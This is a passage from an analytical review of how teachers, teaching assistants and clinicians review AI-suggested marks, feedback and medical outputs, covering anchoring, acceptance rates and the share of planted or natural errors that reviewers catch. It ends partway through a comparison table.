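The reported ratings also don't fit the explanation that AI's perceived competence widened the gap. That would require teachers to rate the AI as more able than the human grader. Goulas and colleagues say teachers did, but elsewhere they report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher on both kinds of error. If the second report is right, and if teachers keep more of the suggested mark when they think the grader is more able, the path through ability should have reduced the gap under the AI label, as it did on the lenient error (−0.285). The experiment is good evidence that the label mattered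 on harsh marks, but the reason is still unclear.

The study also didn't test the effect of volume. Each teacher marked only one exercise, in a survey that took a median of about seven minutes. Every suggested mark was wrong, so there was no run of correct marks to make teachers complacent. The checklist also removed most of the work of marking. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely on the AI more, or could prompt stronger independent judgment. To measure the effect of volume, a study would need to give each reviewer many items with errors planted among them, as researchers have done in medicine.

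### Can a machine's warning change a mark?

An AI output can influence a mark without suggesting one. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language course paper on online education. Before reading it, teachers saw a fictitious report from an AI-text detector, which put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. In half of each group, the report also highlighted four formulaic sentences in red and included wording that pointed to them. These are the average marks out of 100:

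| AI content in the report | No highlighting | Red highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The higher percentage lowered the paper's score by almost 13 marks without highlighting, and by more than 20 with it. Highlighting made no significant difference when the report showed 7%, but lowered the score by nine marks when it showed 87%. Teachers apparently judged the same four sentences much more harshly once they suspected that a machine had written them.

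Du and colleagues suggest that the percentage may have acted as an anchor. If so, it worked differently from a suggested mark. A teacher marking out of 100 who was simply drawn to the number 87 would have given a higher mark, but these teachers gave lower ones because they were responding to what the number meant.

Some teachers may have been penalising suspected cheating, which could be reasonable if the report were trustworthy. But they also gave the highlighted paper a lower rating for logical structure, 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 without highlighting, even though its argument was the same whoever had written it. Their ratings of originality, language and structure were so closely correlated that they probably reflect one general impression of the paper.

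The contrast between 7% and 87% is also extreme. No group marked the paper without a report, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the high figure lowering marks and how much from the low figure reassuring teachers. An AI draft may include flags and highlighted passages as well as a mark, so a teacher signing it off could reject the suggested mark and still mark lower because of the flags.

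### When does following the machine improve marks?

Anchoring can be harmless, or even useful, if the machine is accurate, because a teacher who moves toward a mark that is usually right will usually end up closer to the right mark. An experiment with tutors makes it possible to work out how accurate the machine has to be.

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research panel judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise counted as effective if it was specific and credited the student's effort rather than their ability. Each person judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of four versions with AI advice. The researchers set the AI to be right on 16 of every 20 examples, including the first five.

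The simplest version showed only the AI's verdict. Because the researchers knew which examples the AI would get wrong, they could compare how people did on those same kinds of example with and without its advice:

| Group | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 74.9% | 48.4% | 69.6% |
| Tutors, AI verdict | 79.4% | 34.0% | 70.3% |
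| Non-tutors, no AI | 77.7% | 46.4% | 71.4% |
| Non-tutors, AI verdict | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74.2% |

In the column for examples where the AI was wrong, seeing the AI's verdict lowered tutors' accuracy from 48% to 34%. The 34% is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that tutors caught when they could see its verdict. Their overall accuracy still rose slightly, because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong.

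Whether the advice helps overall depends on the error rate, e. Let g be the gain in accuracy on items that the AI gets right, and l the loss on items that it gets wrong. Then the advice improves overall accuracy only if:

(1 − e) × g > e × l, or equivalently e < g ÷ (g + l)

For the tutors, g is 4.5 percentage points and l is 14.4, so the break-even error rate is about 24%, compared with about 29% for the non-tutors. At the experiment's error rate of 20%, the advice helped the tutors only slightly. If the error rate were 5% and the tutors behaved in the same way, the advice would raise their accuracy by about 3.6 points. At 40%, it would lower their accuracy by about 3 points. These figures are rough because people might trust the AI less if it were wrong more often, and because the task was a yes-or-no judgment rather than an essay mark.

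In the experiment, approving all of the AI's verdicts unread would have given an accuracy of 80%, which no group reached in any version. Non-tutors who saw the verdict with both an explanation and highlighting came closest, at 76.8%. Trained tutors were better than non-tutors at catching the AI's errors, but they were less accurate overall because they more often rejected correct verdicts, and there were too few errors to make up the difference.

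So rubber-stamping can produce more correct outputs than real checking. But it catches no errors, and some errors matter more than others. A school might accept several needless one-point changes to avoid giving a zero to an essay that deserves a six. The result also depends on the reviewers' skill. These "experienced" tutors had an average age of 22, and without AI they were no better at the task than the non-tutors.

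A written explanation of the AI's verdict made people more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Tutors caught 34% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw the verdict alone, but 25% when they also saw an explanation. With explanations, they also rejected correct verdicts less often. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy, and people took longer with them.

### When does it spread a shared error?

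The break-even calculation treats each answer as right or wrong, but marks can be wrong by different amounts and in a consistent direction. Suppose a teacher's marks and a machine's are each typically off by 6 marks out of 100, with independent errors and no bias. A teacher who always moves halfway toward the machine's mark cuts the typical error to about 4.2. If the machine is also 10 marks too harsh on average, moving halfway makes the typical error about 6.6, which is worse than ignoring the machine. Moving halfway reduces the typical error only if the machine's bias is below about 8.5 marks.

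Even a smaller bias can give teachers the same error, which a second marker is then less likely to catch. When ten teachers mark independently, some will be harsh and others generous, and a second marker has a good chance of disagreeing with a bad mark. If all ten move toward the marks of the same harsh machine, every student loses marks. A second marker who has also seen the machine's mark will probably agree with the first because both were influenced by it, which is also why the raters in the GRE experiment looked more reliable.

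Current models can mark harshly enough for this to matter. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared marks from seven models with those of teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, using rubric items worth 100 points. All seven models gave lower marks on average, by between 6.3 points for Haiku 4.5 and 48.1 for GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5.5, whose marks correlated best with the assistants', averaged 41.2 points lower. A teacher who moved a quarter of the way toward its marks would take about ten points off the average project.

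The models used a slightly different rubric from the assistants and had no report on how the students' code ran, so a better set-up might shrink these gaps. But the models erred in the direction in which the Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague.

An AI whose marks are right on average can still pass errors on to markers who see them. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI marks for physics essays averaged about 14 below the human marks. Giving the AI five marked examples brought its average to within 2.3 marks of the human average. Its marks also varied less than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 4.3 compared with 6.1. The paper warns that a model can match the average and spread of human marks by learning what scores to expect, without learning to tell a good essay from a bad one.

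If an AI marks strong essays too low and weak ones too high, a teacher who anchors on its marks will err in the same directions. *Can AI Grade Like a Human?* found both errors in an AI's marks for university coursework. The Greek experiment reproduced this pattern on a small scale by assigning the same mark of 5 to work that deserved an 8 and work that deserved a 2. The teachers corrected only part of each error, so their sign-off would have left the stronger student's mark too low and the weaker student's too high.

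Some of the errors that markers share with machines affect AI-generated essays. According to ETS's *AI assisted writing implications for automated scoring*, e-rater gave these essays higher scores than human raters did. ETS trained e-rater on essays written by people, in which strong language usually goes with strong writing overall. AI-generated essays can have excellent language but a thin argument. A human marker is supposed to notice the thin argument, but is less likely to mark it down after seeing a high score.

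A second AI checker may not help if it can see the first one's mark. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave language models a randomly chosen earlier score along with the text to be judged, and concluded that earlier scores make their judgments less independent too.

Anchoring also makes it harder for a school to find out how accurate its AI is. If the school compares the AI's marks with the final marks teachers approved, the AI will look more accurate the more the teachers deferred to it. In the Greek experiment, the mark of 5 labelled as the AI's was three points too harsh, and teachers' final marks were on average about 1.6 points from the fair mark. If those final marks were all too low, a school that used them as its standard would conclude that the AI was only about 1.4 points too harsh. To measure the AI's errors properly, the school needs at least a sample of marks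 from teachers who haven't yet seen the AI's.

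## How often do teachers change AI-written feedback?

Teachers usually send an AI-drafted comment unchanged if they asked for the draft, but they ignore most drafts if feedback is optional. Across the studies that log these choices, reviewers keep or use between about 13% and 97% of the AI output. Much of that range seems to come from what the software requires reviewers to do.

### What did teachers on Tutoria change?

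*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* uses logs from Tutoria, a platform for marking short written answers. Its users include school and university teachers in Brazil. The teacher first tags an answer, or parts of it, as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts a comment from the question, the answer and the tag, and the teacher can send the draft as it is, edit it or rewrite it. The logs cover 1,349 drafts and 117 teachers, from both controlled studies and ordinary classes.

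Teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) unchanged, and 57 of the 117 teachers never edited one. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the quarter who edited most often changed more than a third and the top tenth about two-thirds.

Some of this variation probably arises because some teachers handled only a few drafts. The average was 11.5 drafts per teacher, but the standard deviation was 39.6, so a few teachers must have handled a great many, and at least one handled more than 140, over a tenth of the total. If a teacher handled only three drafts and had a 22% chance of editing each, there would be a 47% chance that they edited none. Editing two of the three would put them near the top tenth of teachers by edit rate.

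The paper doesn't break down edit rates by the number of drafts a teacher handled, so it can't show whether the busiest teachers edited less. It also doesn't show whether teachers paid less attention to their hundredth draft than to their first.

The drafts that teachers edited averaged 48 words, compared with 42 for the rest, and editing cut them to an average of 41. Coders also sorted the distinct messages by type. "Corrective" comments mostly told students whether they were right, or gave the answer. "High-information" comments added explanations or strategies. Teachers edited 28% of the high-information drafts and 16% of the corrective ones.

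Most edits look like trimming. The edited comments stayed close in meaning to the drafts, with an average similarity of 0.88 on a measure where 1 means practically the same content. In one exception, a teacher replaced a draft that congratulated the student with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." In others, teachers translated an English draft into Portuguese or added a warning about plagiarism. Only some of the 22% of drafts that teachers edited can have been wrong, so the edit rate is a poor measure of how many errors they caught.

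Teachers who sent a draft unchanged had still judged the answer before the draft was written. A teacher who tagged an answer carefully and then sent a sensible comment had done the important part of the work, but the logs would look the same if the teacher had tagged the answer at a glance. The researchers warn against treating acceptance as agreement, since teachers may accept a draft because they are short of time or find editing a nuisance.

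### Can software predict an edit from the draft?

The researchers also trained models to predict, from a draft's text alone, whether a teacher would edit it. The best model had an AUC of 0.75 when tested on teachers whose drafts were not in the training data.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen edited draft higher than a randomly chosen unedited one. For this model, that probability is about three in four. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

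The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model's true performance could be barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 82%, but a model that always predicted "no edit" would be right 78% of the time across the whole dataset.

Even a much better model would predict only what teachers change. If teachers regularly overlook a certain kind of error, the model learns to treat drafts containing it as safe, so a school that uses predicted edits to decide which drafts need a closer look could miss that error too.

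### What happens when feedback is optional?

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in a machine-learning course at Princeton. Eleven teaching assistants marked four homework assignments from 88 students. They had to give every answer a mark, but comments were optional. For a randomly chosen half of the 2,828 submissions, the software showed an AI-drafted comment after the teaching assistant clicked "Done Grading". The teaching assistant could use, edit or ignore the comment.

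Assistants commented on 21.7% of the submissions without a draft and 32.5% of those with one, a difference of 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.0). When they commented on a submission that had a draft, they used the draft 54% of the time, so they used about 18% of all the drafts they saw.

| Homework | Commented, no draft | Commented, draft shown | Used the draft when commenting | Used the draft, out of all drafts shown |
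|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 25% | 78% | 20% |
| 3 | 24% | 36% | 43% | 15% |
| 4 | 8% | 21% | 34% | 7% |

Among submissions that got a comment, the share in which assistants used the draft rose at first but then fell to 34%. As a share of all the drafts shown, use fell with every assignment. This is evidence against the idea that assistants copy more and more as they see more drafts.

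The drop in draft use at Princeton may reflect fatigue rather than greater care. The assistants also commented less on submissions without drafts, and some told the researchers that their workload grew during the term. An assistant who was short of time on this course could leave no comment. Where a rule requires a person to approve every draft, the easiest thing for a tired reviewer to do is approve it, so the same fatigue could increase rubber-stamping.

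Mahinpei and colleagues also measured how much of each draft ended up in the final comment. Their measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then adjusts for length. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no words in common score 0. The average score was 0.60, which the researchers interpret as a sign that assistants adapted the drafts rather than copying them.

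In interviews, several assistants described doing just that, but the average alone is weak evidence of it. An assistant who cut a 40-word draft to its first 17 words and added nothing would score 0.60. The average would also be 0.60 if six in ten comments were exact copies and the others had nothing in common with the draft. It includes comments whose writers said they hadn't used the draft.

Graduate assistants also used the drafts more than undergraduates did, a difference the average doesn't show. Graduates used the draft in 82% of their comments, with an average overlap of 0.76, compared with 41% and 0.51 for undergraduates. Yet graduates rated the drafts as less useful, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3. This resembles the Greek teachers, who distrusted AI but left its harsh marks partly in place. Each question had a single marker, so differences between the questions may explain some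 of the gap between graduates and undergraduates.

The researchers found no significant change in the time assistants spent per character of feedback, but the experiment can't rule out a large saving. The average without drafts was only 0.27 seconds per character, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a saving of 0.39 seconds to an increase of 0.97. On the first two assignments, the raw averages with drafts were about half those without. On the third, the average with drafts was much higher and very uncertain.

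The course's instructors wanted assistants to finish marking before seeing an AI draft, to reduce over-reliance on it. An earlier case study, *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Ribeiro, 2026), suggests they were right to worry about AI marks. It compared marks for 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but o3-mini matched them only 63% to 67% of the time, and only 33% on the last part. o3-mini is an older model, so current models may do better.

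Marking first also revealed some disagreements. After seeing the draft, assistants in the field experiment said they would reconsider their mark on 3.9% of submissions (about 55 of 1,410). Several said that drafts had pointed out errors they had missed. One assistant liked that a draft might catch a minor mistake "if I get lazy with grading", but expecting a draft could also tempt assistants to mark less carefully.

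### Does it matter how easy it is to accept a suggestion?

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports a trial in a University of Michigan economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The assistants used FeedbackWriter, software that checked each essay against about 35 rubric items, such as whether the student had explained who bears the burden of a tax. For each item, it assessed whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. This lets us compare two kinds of suggestion given to the same assistants on the same essays.

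The AI's judgment stood unless the assistant reversed it, but the comment box started empty. The assistant had to click to insert the AI's suggestion or a stock comment from previous years, or write a new one.

Assistants left 88.7% of the AI's judgments in place but inserted only 3,141 AI comments across 24,853 rubric items, or about 13%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an essay that meets a requirement often needs no comment. Even so, the gap shows that an acceptance rate can depend heavily on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If FeedbackWriter had sent every comment that an assistant didn't delete, students would probably have received many more.

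Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, the university's summary of the trial, reports that assistants "agreed with" about 88% of the AI's judgments. The logs record only that the assistants left those judgments unchanged. In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgment before checking the AI's, but the software displayed the AI's judgment alongside the essay from the start.

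The assistants corrected the AI's judgments partly because they used those judgments to set scores. But they moved its highlights only 11 times in 703 essays, because moving a highlight didn't affect what the student received. Some told the researchers that once they had found the relevant text, they saw little value in correcting the highlight. An unchanged highlight therefore doesn't show that the assistant thought it was right.

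Assistants flipped about 4.6 of the AI's judgments per essay on the first assignment but only 0.7 on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which made the AI more accurate. The two groups of assistants swapped conditions between assignments, so different people reviewed the AI's judgments each time, and the drop doesn't show that the same assistants became less careful.

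Within each assignment, the same assistants reviewed both the first and final drafts. On the first assignment, they made 4.7 flips per essay on first drafts and 4.4 on final drafts. On the second, they made 0.7 and 0.8. There is no sign of a decline between drafts, though two rounds of marking are a short test.

The assistants spent about as long on each essay with FeedbackWriter as without it, but their feedback was much longer, averaging 286 words compared with 157. The researchers say much of the time went on checking and editing suggestions one by one. By contrast, *Empowering Instructors with AI* (Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which AI drafts helped 65 university instructors give detailed feedback in less time. Neither result measures how well people checked the AI's work. Drafts can save typing without shortening the review, and reviewers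 may not use the saved time to look for errors.

Students who received the AI-assisted feedback wrote revisions that scored 0.5 standard deviations higher, roughly the difference between the 50th and 70th percentiles. However, the researchers scored the revisions with the same AI pipeline that had suggested the feedback, so part of the gain may have come from students learning to meet the rubric as the AI applied it. The two groups did about equally well on a later test of the same economics, which people graded without knowing which feedback each student had received.

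### Why do the rates differ so much?

The acceptance rate was even higher on Studitory, an Australian exam-preparation platform where AI marks take effect without anyone's approval. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-Judge in Education* that users overrode the AI on 92 (2.9%) of the 3,166 answers the platform processed in about five weeks. The users left no reasons for the changes.

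| AI output | How a person accepts it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Studitory marks | Do nothing | 97% |
| FeedbackWriter judgments | Leave the judgment as it is | 89% |
| Tutoria comments | Send the draft unchanged | 78% |
| Princeton comments | Choose to comment, then use or adapt the draft | 18% |
| FeedbackWriter comments | Click to insert the comment | 13% |

This pattern doesn't prove that effort explains the differences, because the platforms used different models and tasks, and some suggestions were surely better than others. The last two rows also include comments that assistants edited, whereas the Tutoria row doesn't. The comparison within FeedbackWriter is the most informative because the assistants and essays were the same.

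Whether feedback is optional matters too. Tutoria's teachers clicked a button to generate each draft, and every draft in the dataset led to a comment, so the teachers had already decided to give feedback. Princeton's assistants saw drafts they hadn't asked for, often on correct answers that they thought needed no comment. When they had a draft, they commented on 84% of submissions with mistakes but only 17% of those without. Many of the ignored drafts were probably fine but unnecessary.

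What it means to accept AI feedback depends on what the person had already decided before seeing it. At Princeton, the assistant had already given a mark, so accepting a draft couldn't mean approving an AI mark unread. On Tutoria, the teacher had decided whether the answer was right but not what to say about it. FeedbackWriter showed its judgment while the assistant was still assessing the essay, which creates more opportunity for anchoring. Assistants who used it gave more consistent scores than those working without AI, which could reflect a better shared understanding of the rubric or just the shared influence of the AI's judgments.

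A school could therefore raise its acceptance rate by changing the software, with no change in the AI's accuracy or the teachers' care. It could send comments by default, for example, or show drafts only for answers that contain mistakes. Comparing acceptance rates between two schools is not very useful unless their software works the same way.

### How many of the accepted outputs were wrong?

None of these studies recorded which of the reviewed outputs were wrong, so they can't show what share of errors reviewers caught. In the pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, 18% of the teachers who answered a survey said that the AI's feedback was incorrect or misleading. One teacher found that the AI had marked some students out of 20 on a ten-point assignment. But only 13 teachers answered, and the 18% is a share of teachers rather than of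 comments. The study doesn't report how often teachers changed the AI's output.

Studitory's low override rate would be worrying if the AI made many mistakes. By the acceptance-rate formula, users caught at most 29% of the errors if 10% of the AI's marks were wrong, but could have caught them all if only 2% were wrong. In a separate test, the AI gave one mark out of four to an economics answer that a human tutor had given full marks and called a model response. Its instructions treated "discuss" as always requiring both sides of an argument, which Xu and colleagues describe as incorrect. The same rule could lower marks on other "discuss" questions.

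FeedbackWriter comes closest to measuring the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. An expert judged 60 randomly chosen essays on all 35 rubric items, and the AI matched the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgments, which suggests an error rate of about 15.4%. Assistants in the trial changed only 11.3% of the AI's judgments. If the two sets of essays are comparable and the expert was always right, the assistants caught at most 73% of the errors and left an average of at least 1.4 wrong judgments per essay uncorrected.

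The true catch rate could be much lower, because 73% assumes every change fixed a real error. The expert may also have read the rubric more strictly or more loosely than the course's assistants. In an earlier study for the same project, *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays*, Lu, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) had five assistants compare the AI's feedback with their own. They found the AI could be too rigid, for example by rejecting a correct idea because the student had not used the rubric's wording. But it also accepted a brief mention of a binding minimum wage where one assistant had wanted an explanation.

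Assistants in the later trial found it harder to catch the AI's mistake when it wrongly marked a requirement as met. If the AI marks a requirement as missing, an assistant can look for the relevant passage and overrule the AI if it is there. If the AI marks it as met, nothing prompts the assistant to check. "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something," one said. The assistants therefore preferred an AI that was too strict. That preference makes sense for comments on a first draft, but when giving a final mark, the Greek teachers were more likely to leave a harsh error in place if it came from an AI.

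Researchers could measure the catch rate in a trial like this by having an expert judge the same essays the assistants reviewed, then checking whether the assistants had changed each judgment the AI got wrong. This would take a lot of expert time, since the 60 essays alone took more than 13 hours, or about 13 minutes each.

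## How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

In the medical experiments that most resemble sign-off, reviewers caught between a fifth and a half of the errors. Two studies of real work look more encouraging, but in one, professional transcriptionists working from a recording did most of the correcting.

Researchers can use planted errors to measure how carefully reviewers check AI drafts without the hours of expert marking that the FeedbackWriter essays took, and without relying on reviewers' own accounts. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey, clinicians reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. According to the paper, they might have skimmed only the passages they knew to be safe, or they might have been complacent. With planted errors, a researcher can tell which, because a reviewer who skims only the safe passages will still catch most of the mistakes.

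Most of these studies come from medicine. Physicians approving drafted replies are like teachers approving comments in that both are trained professionals reading fluent text about a case they could assess alone. Medical errors should be easier to catch, because medical questions often have clearer right answers. A reply that treats a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug is wrong, whereas the right mark for an essay is often debatable. But medical errors could also be harder to catch, because a physician may have only a short message from the patient, while a teacher has the whole essay.

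### Wrong replies to patients

Biro and colleagues ran the test that most resembles feedback sign-off and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts were wrong. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors:

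- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

On average, the physicians caught about one-third of the errors, and only one physician fixed all four. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a digest by epocrates, a medical reference service.

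Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each wrong draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft without fixing the mistake. A clinic that counted every edited draft as a caught error would have put the catch rate at around 60%, nearly twice the true figure.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% (15 people) said the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a reply with an error in it.

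The experiment is too small to show which errors were hardest to catch. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from 9% to 49%. The experiment also had no group that answered the messages without a draft, and some physicians might have overlooked the blood clot even without one.

The errors were also probably more frequent than they would be in practice. Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, or 22%. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 7.7% of GPT-4's drafts for simulated cancer patients were unsafe to send unedited. Those drafts mostly misjudged the patient's condition and its urgency, much like the drafts about the blood clot and the diabetic child. GPT-4 is an old model, but Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that AI drafts still introduced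 errors in a large study presented this July.

At an error rate of 7.7%, physicians who caught a third of the errors would let through about five unsafe replies in every 100 drafts they signed off. In real clinics, though, they discard most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists live trials in which clinicians used 12% to 36% of drafts. In one trial, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Discarding a draft removes its errors, but the clinician may not have noticed them, since clinicians also complained about tone and relevance.

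### Wrong readings of mammograms

An earlier experiment tested a judgment more like marking. Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks by giving it a category on a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

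| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists gave the correct category on about 27% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. They may have rejected a slightly higher share of the wrong suggestions, because a radiologist could reject one wrong category and choose another. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job. That group still got more than half of these cases wrong.

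In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Correct suggestions presumably helped them, so the fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from incorrect ones.

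*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did measure that baseline. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed and 14 healthy cases in which it marked something.

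The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the system missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But they correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that it wrongly marked, 39% with AI compared with 21% without. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did when the image had three incorrect AI prompts on it.

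One explanation is that readers can inspect a region the AI marks and dismiss it, but when the AI misses a cancer, no mark draws their attention to it. The eye-tracking data slightly support this, since readers looked at fewer points per second on the missed cancers when they had AI (0.44 compared with 0.47). But readers may instead have become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would also make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The study can't rule this out because everyone used the AI second.

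Neither experiment shows that AI makes screening worse overall, because both used far more errors than a working system would produce. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Physicians can also be misled by advice they choose to seek. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. About 70% in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

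The group with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. AI-Rx, a newsletter for clinicians, reports a difference of 14 percentage points (84.9% versus about 71%). As in the mammogram study, the other group received correct advice, which may have helped them and so account for part of the gap. Sánchez also notes that every physician in the trial had the training. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained physicians, but it can't show whether the training helped.

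*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another simulation, in which 223 healthcare professionals made significantly less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI recommendations than with none. So at least some of the participants who made a wrong diagnosis would have been right if they had worked alone.

In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The Greek teachers also left much of the error in a wrong mark uncorrected under either label.

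### Who corrected the dictated notes?

Reviews of AI note-taking often cite a much better result. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *For the record* that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are the share of notes with at least one such error and come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*.

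Zhou and colleagues looked for errors that had occurred naturally instead of planting them. They took 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated at two US health organisations in 2016, listened to the recordings to establish what each physician had said, and then looked for errors at every stage. This method gives known answers without changing how often errors occur, but it takes a lot of work. It is also imperfect, because on a sample of notes each of the two annotators missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found.

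Two people had reviewed each note. A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text, and then the physician reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 | 328 |

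The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors. Physicians' sign-off then removed about half of the 41 that remained, and 29% of the remaining errors of all kinds. These are net figures, since reviewers can also introduce errors. The physicians removed a larger share of clinically significant errors than those in the patient-message experiment, even though the transcriptionists had probably already fixed the easiest ones. But most of the improvement came before sign-off, which reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 14.7% to 7.8%.

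Some of the signatures were clearly rubber stamps. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank marked with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. A physician who had read the note even quickly should have seen them. But physicians had added information to 27% of all the notes and changed the style of a third, so many of them were clearly reading some of what they signed.

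### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often departed from a tool's wrong risk scores when deciding whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needed an investigation. From August 2016, the tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where the records showed something else, which made some of the scores wrong.

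*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown, using calls from before and after the tool's introduction. When the tool labelled a case highest-risk, it recommended an investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline. Staff investigated 66% of the cases with this label, but only 57% of those that had received it because of the fault.

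Staff overrode 43% of the wrong labels, but those overrides shouldn't all be counted as error detection, because staff overrode 34% of labels overall. They had good reasons, such as what the caller had told them or a recent investigation of the same family. They were somewhat more likely to override wrong labels, so they weren't overriding at random.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Some families belonged in the highest-risk group but were shown with a much lower score. Staff investigated them about as often as families whose score was correct, even when the fault had lowered the score by more than 12 points.

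"Wrong" here means different from what the tool should have calculated, and a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. But the investigations suggest that staff were responding to real risk. Of the underestimated cases they investigated in that 11-to-15 band, more than half led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others in the band.

The tool did influence staff. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the highest-risk label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they still did not follow the tool in every case.

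### What makes an error catchable?

The table compares the results and shows what each reviewer could check the output against. The rates aren't a ranking because the errors differed in kind and difficulty.

| Wrong output | What the reviewer could check it against | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted replies to patients | The patient's message | About 33% |
| Suggested mammogram categories | The image | 20–46% |
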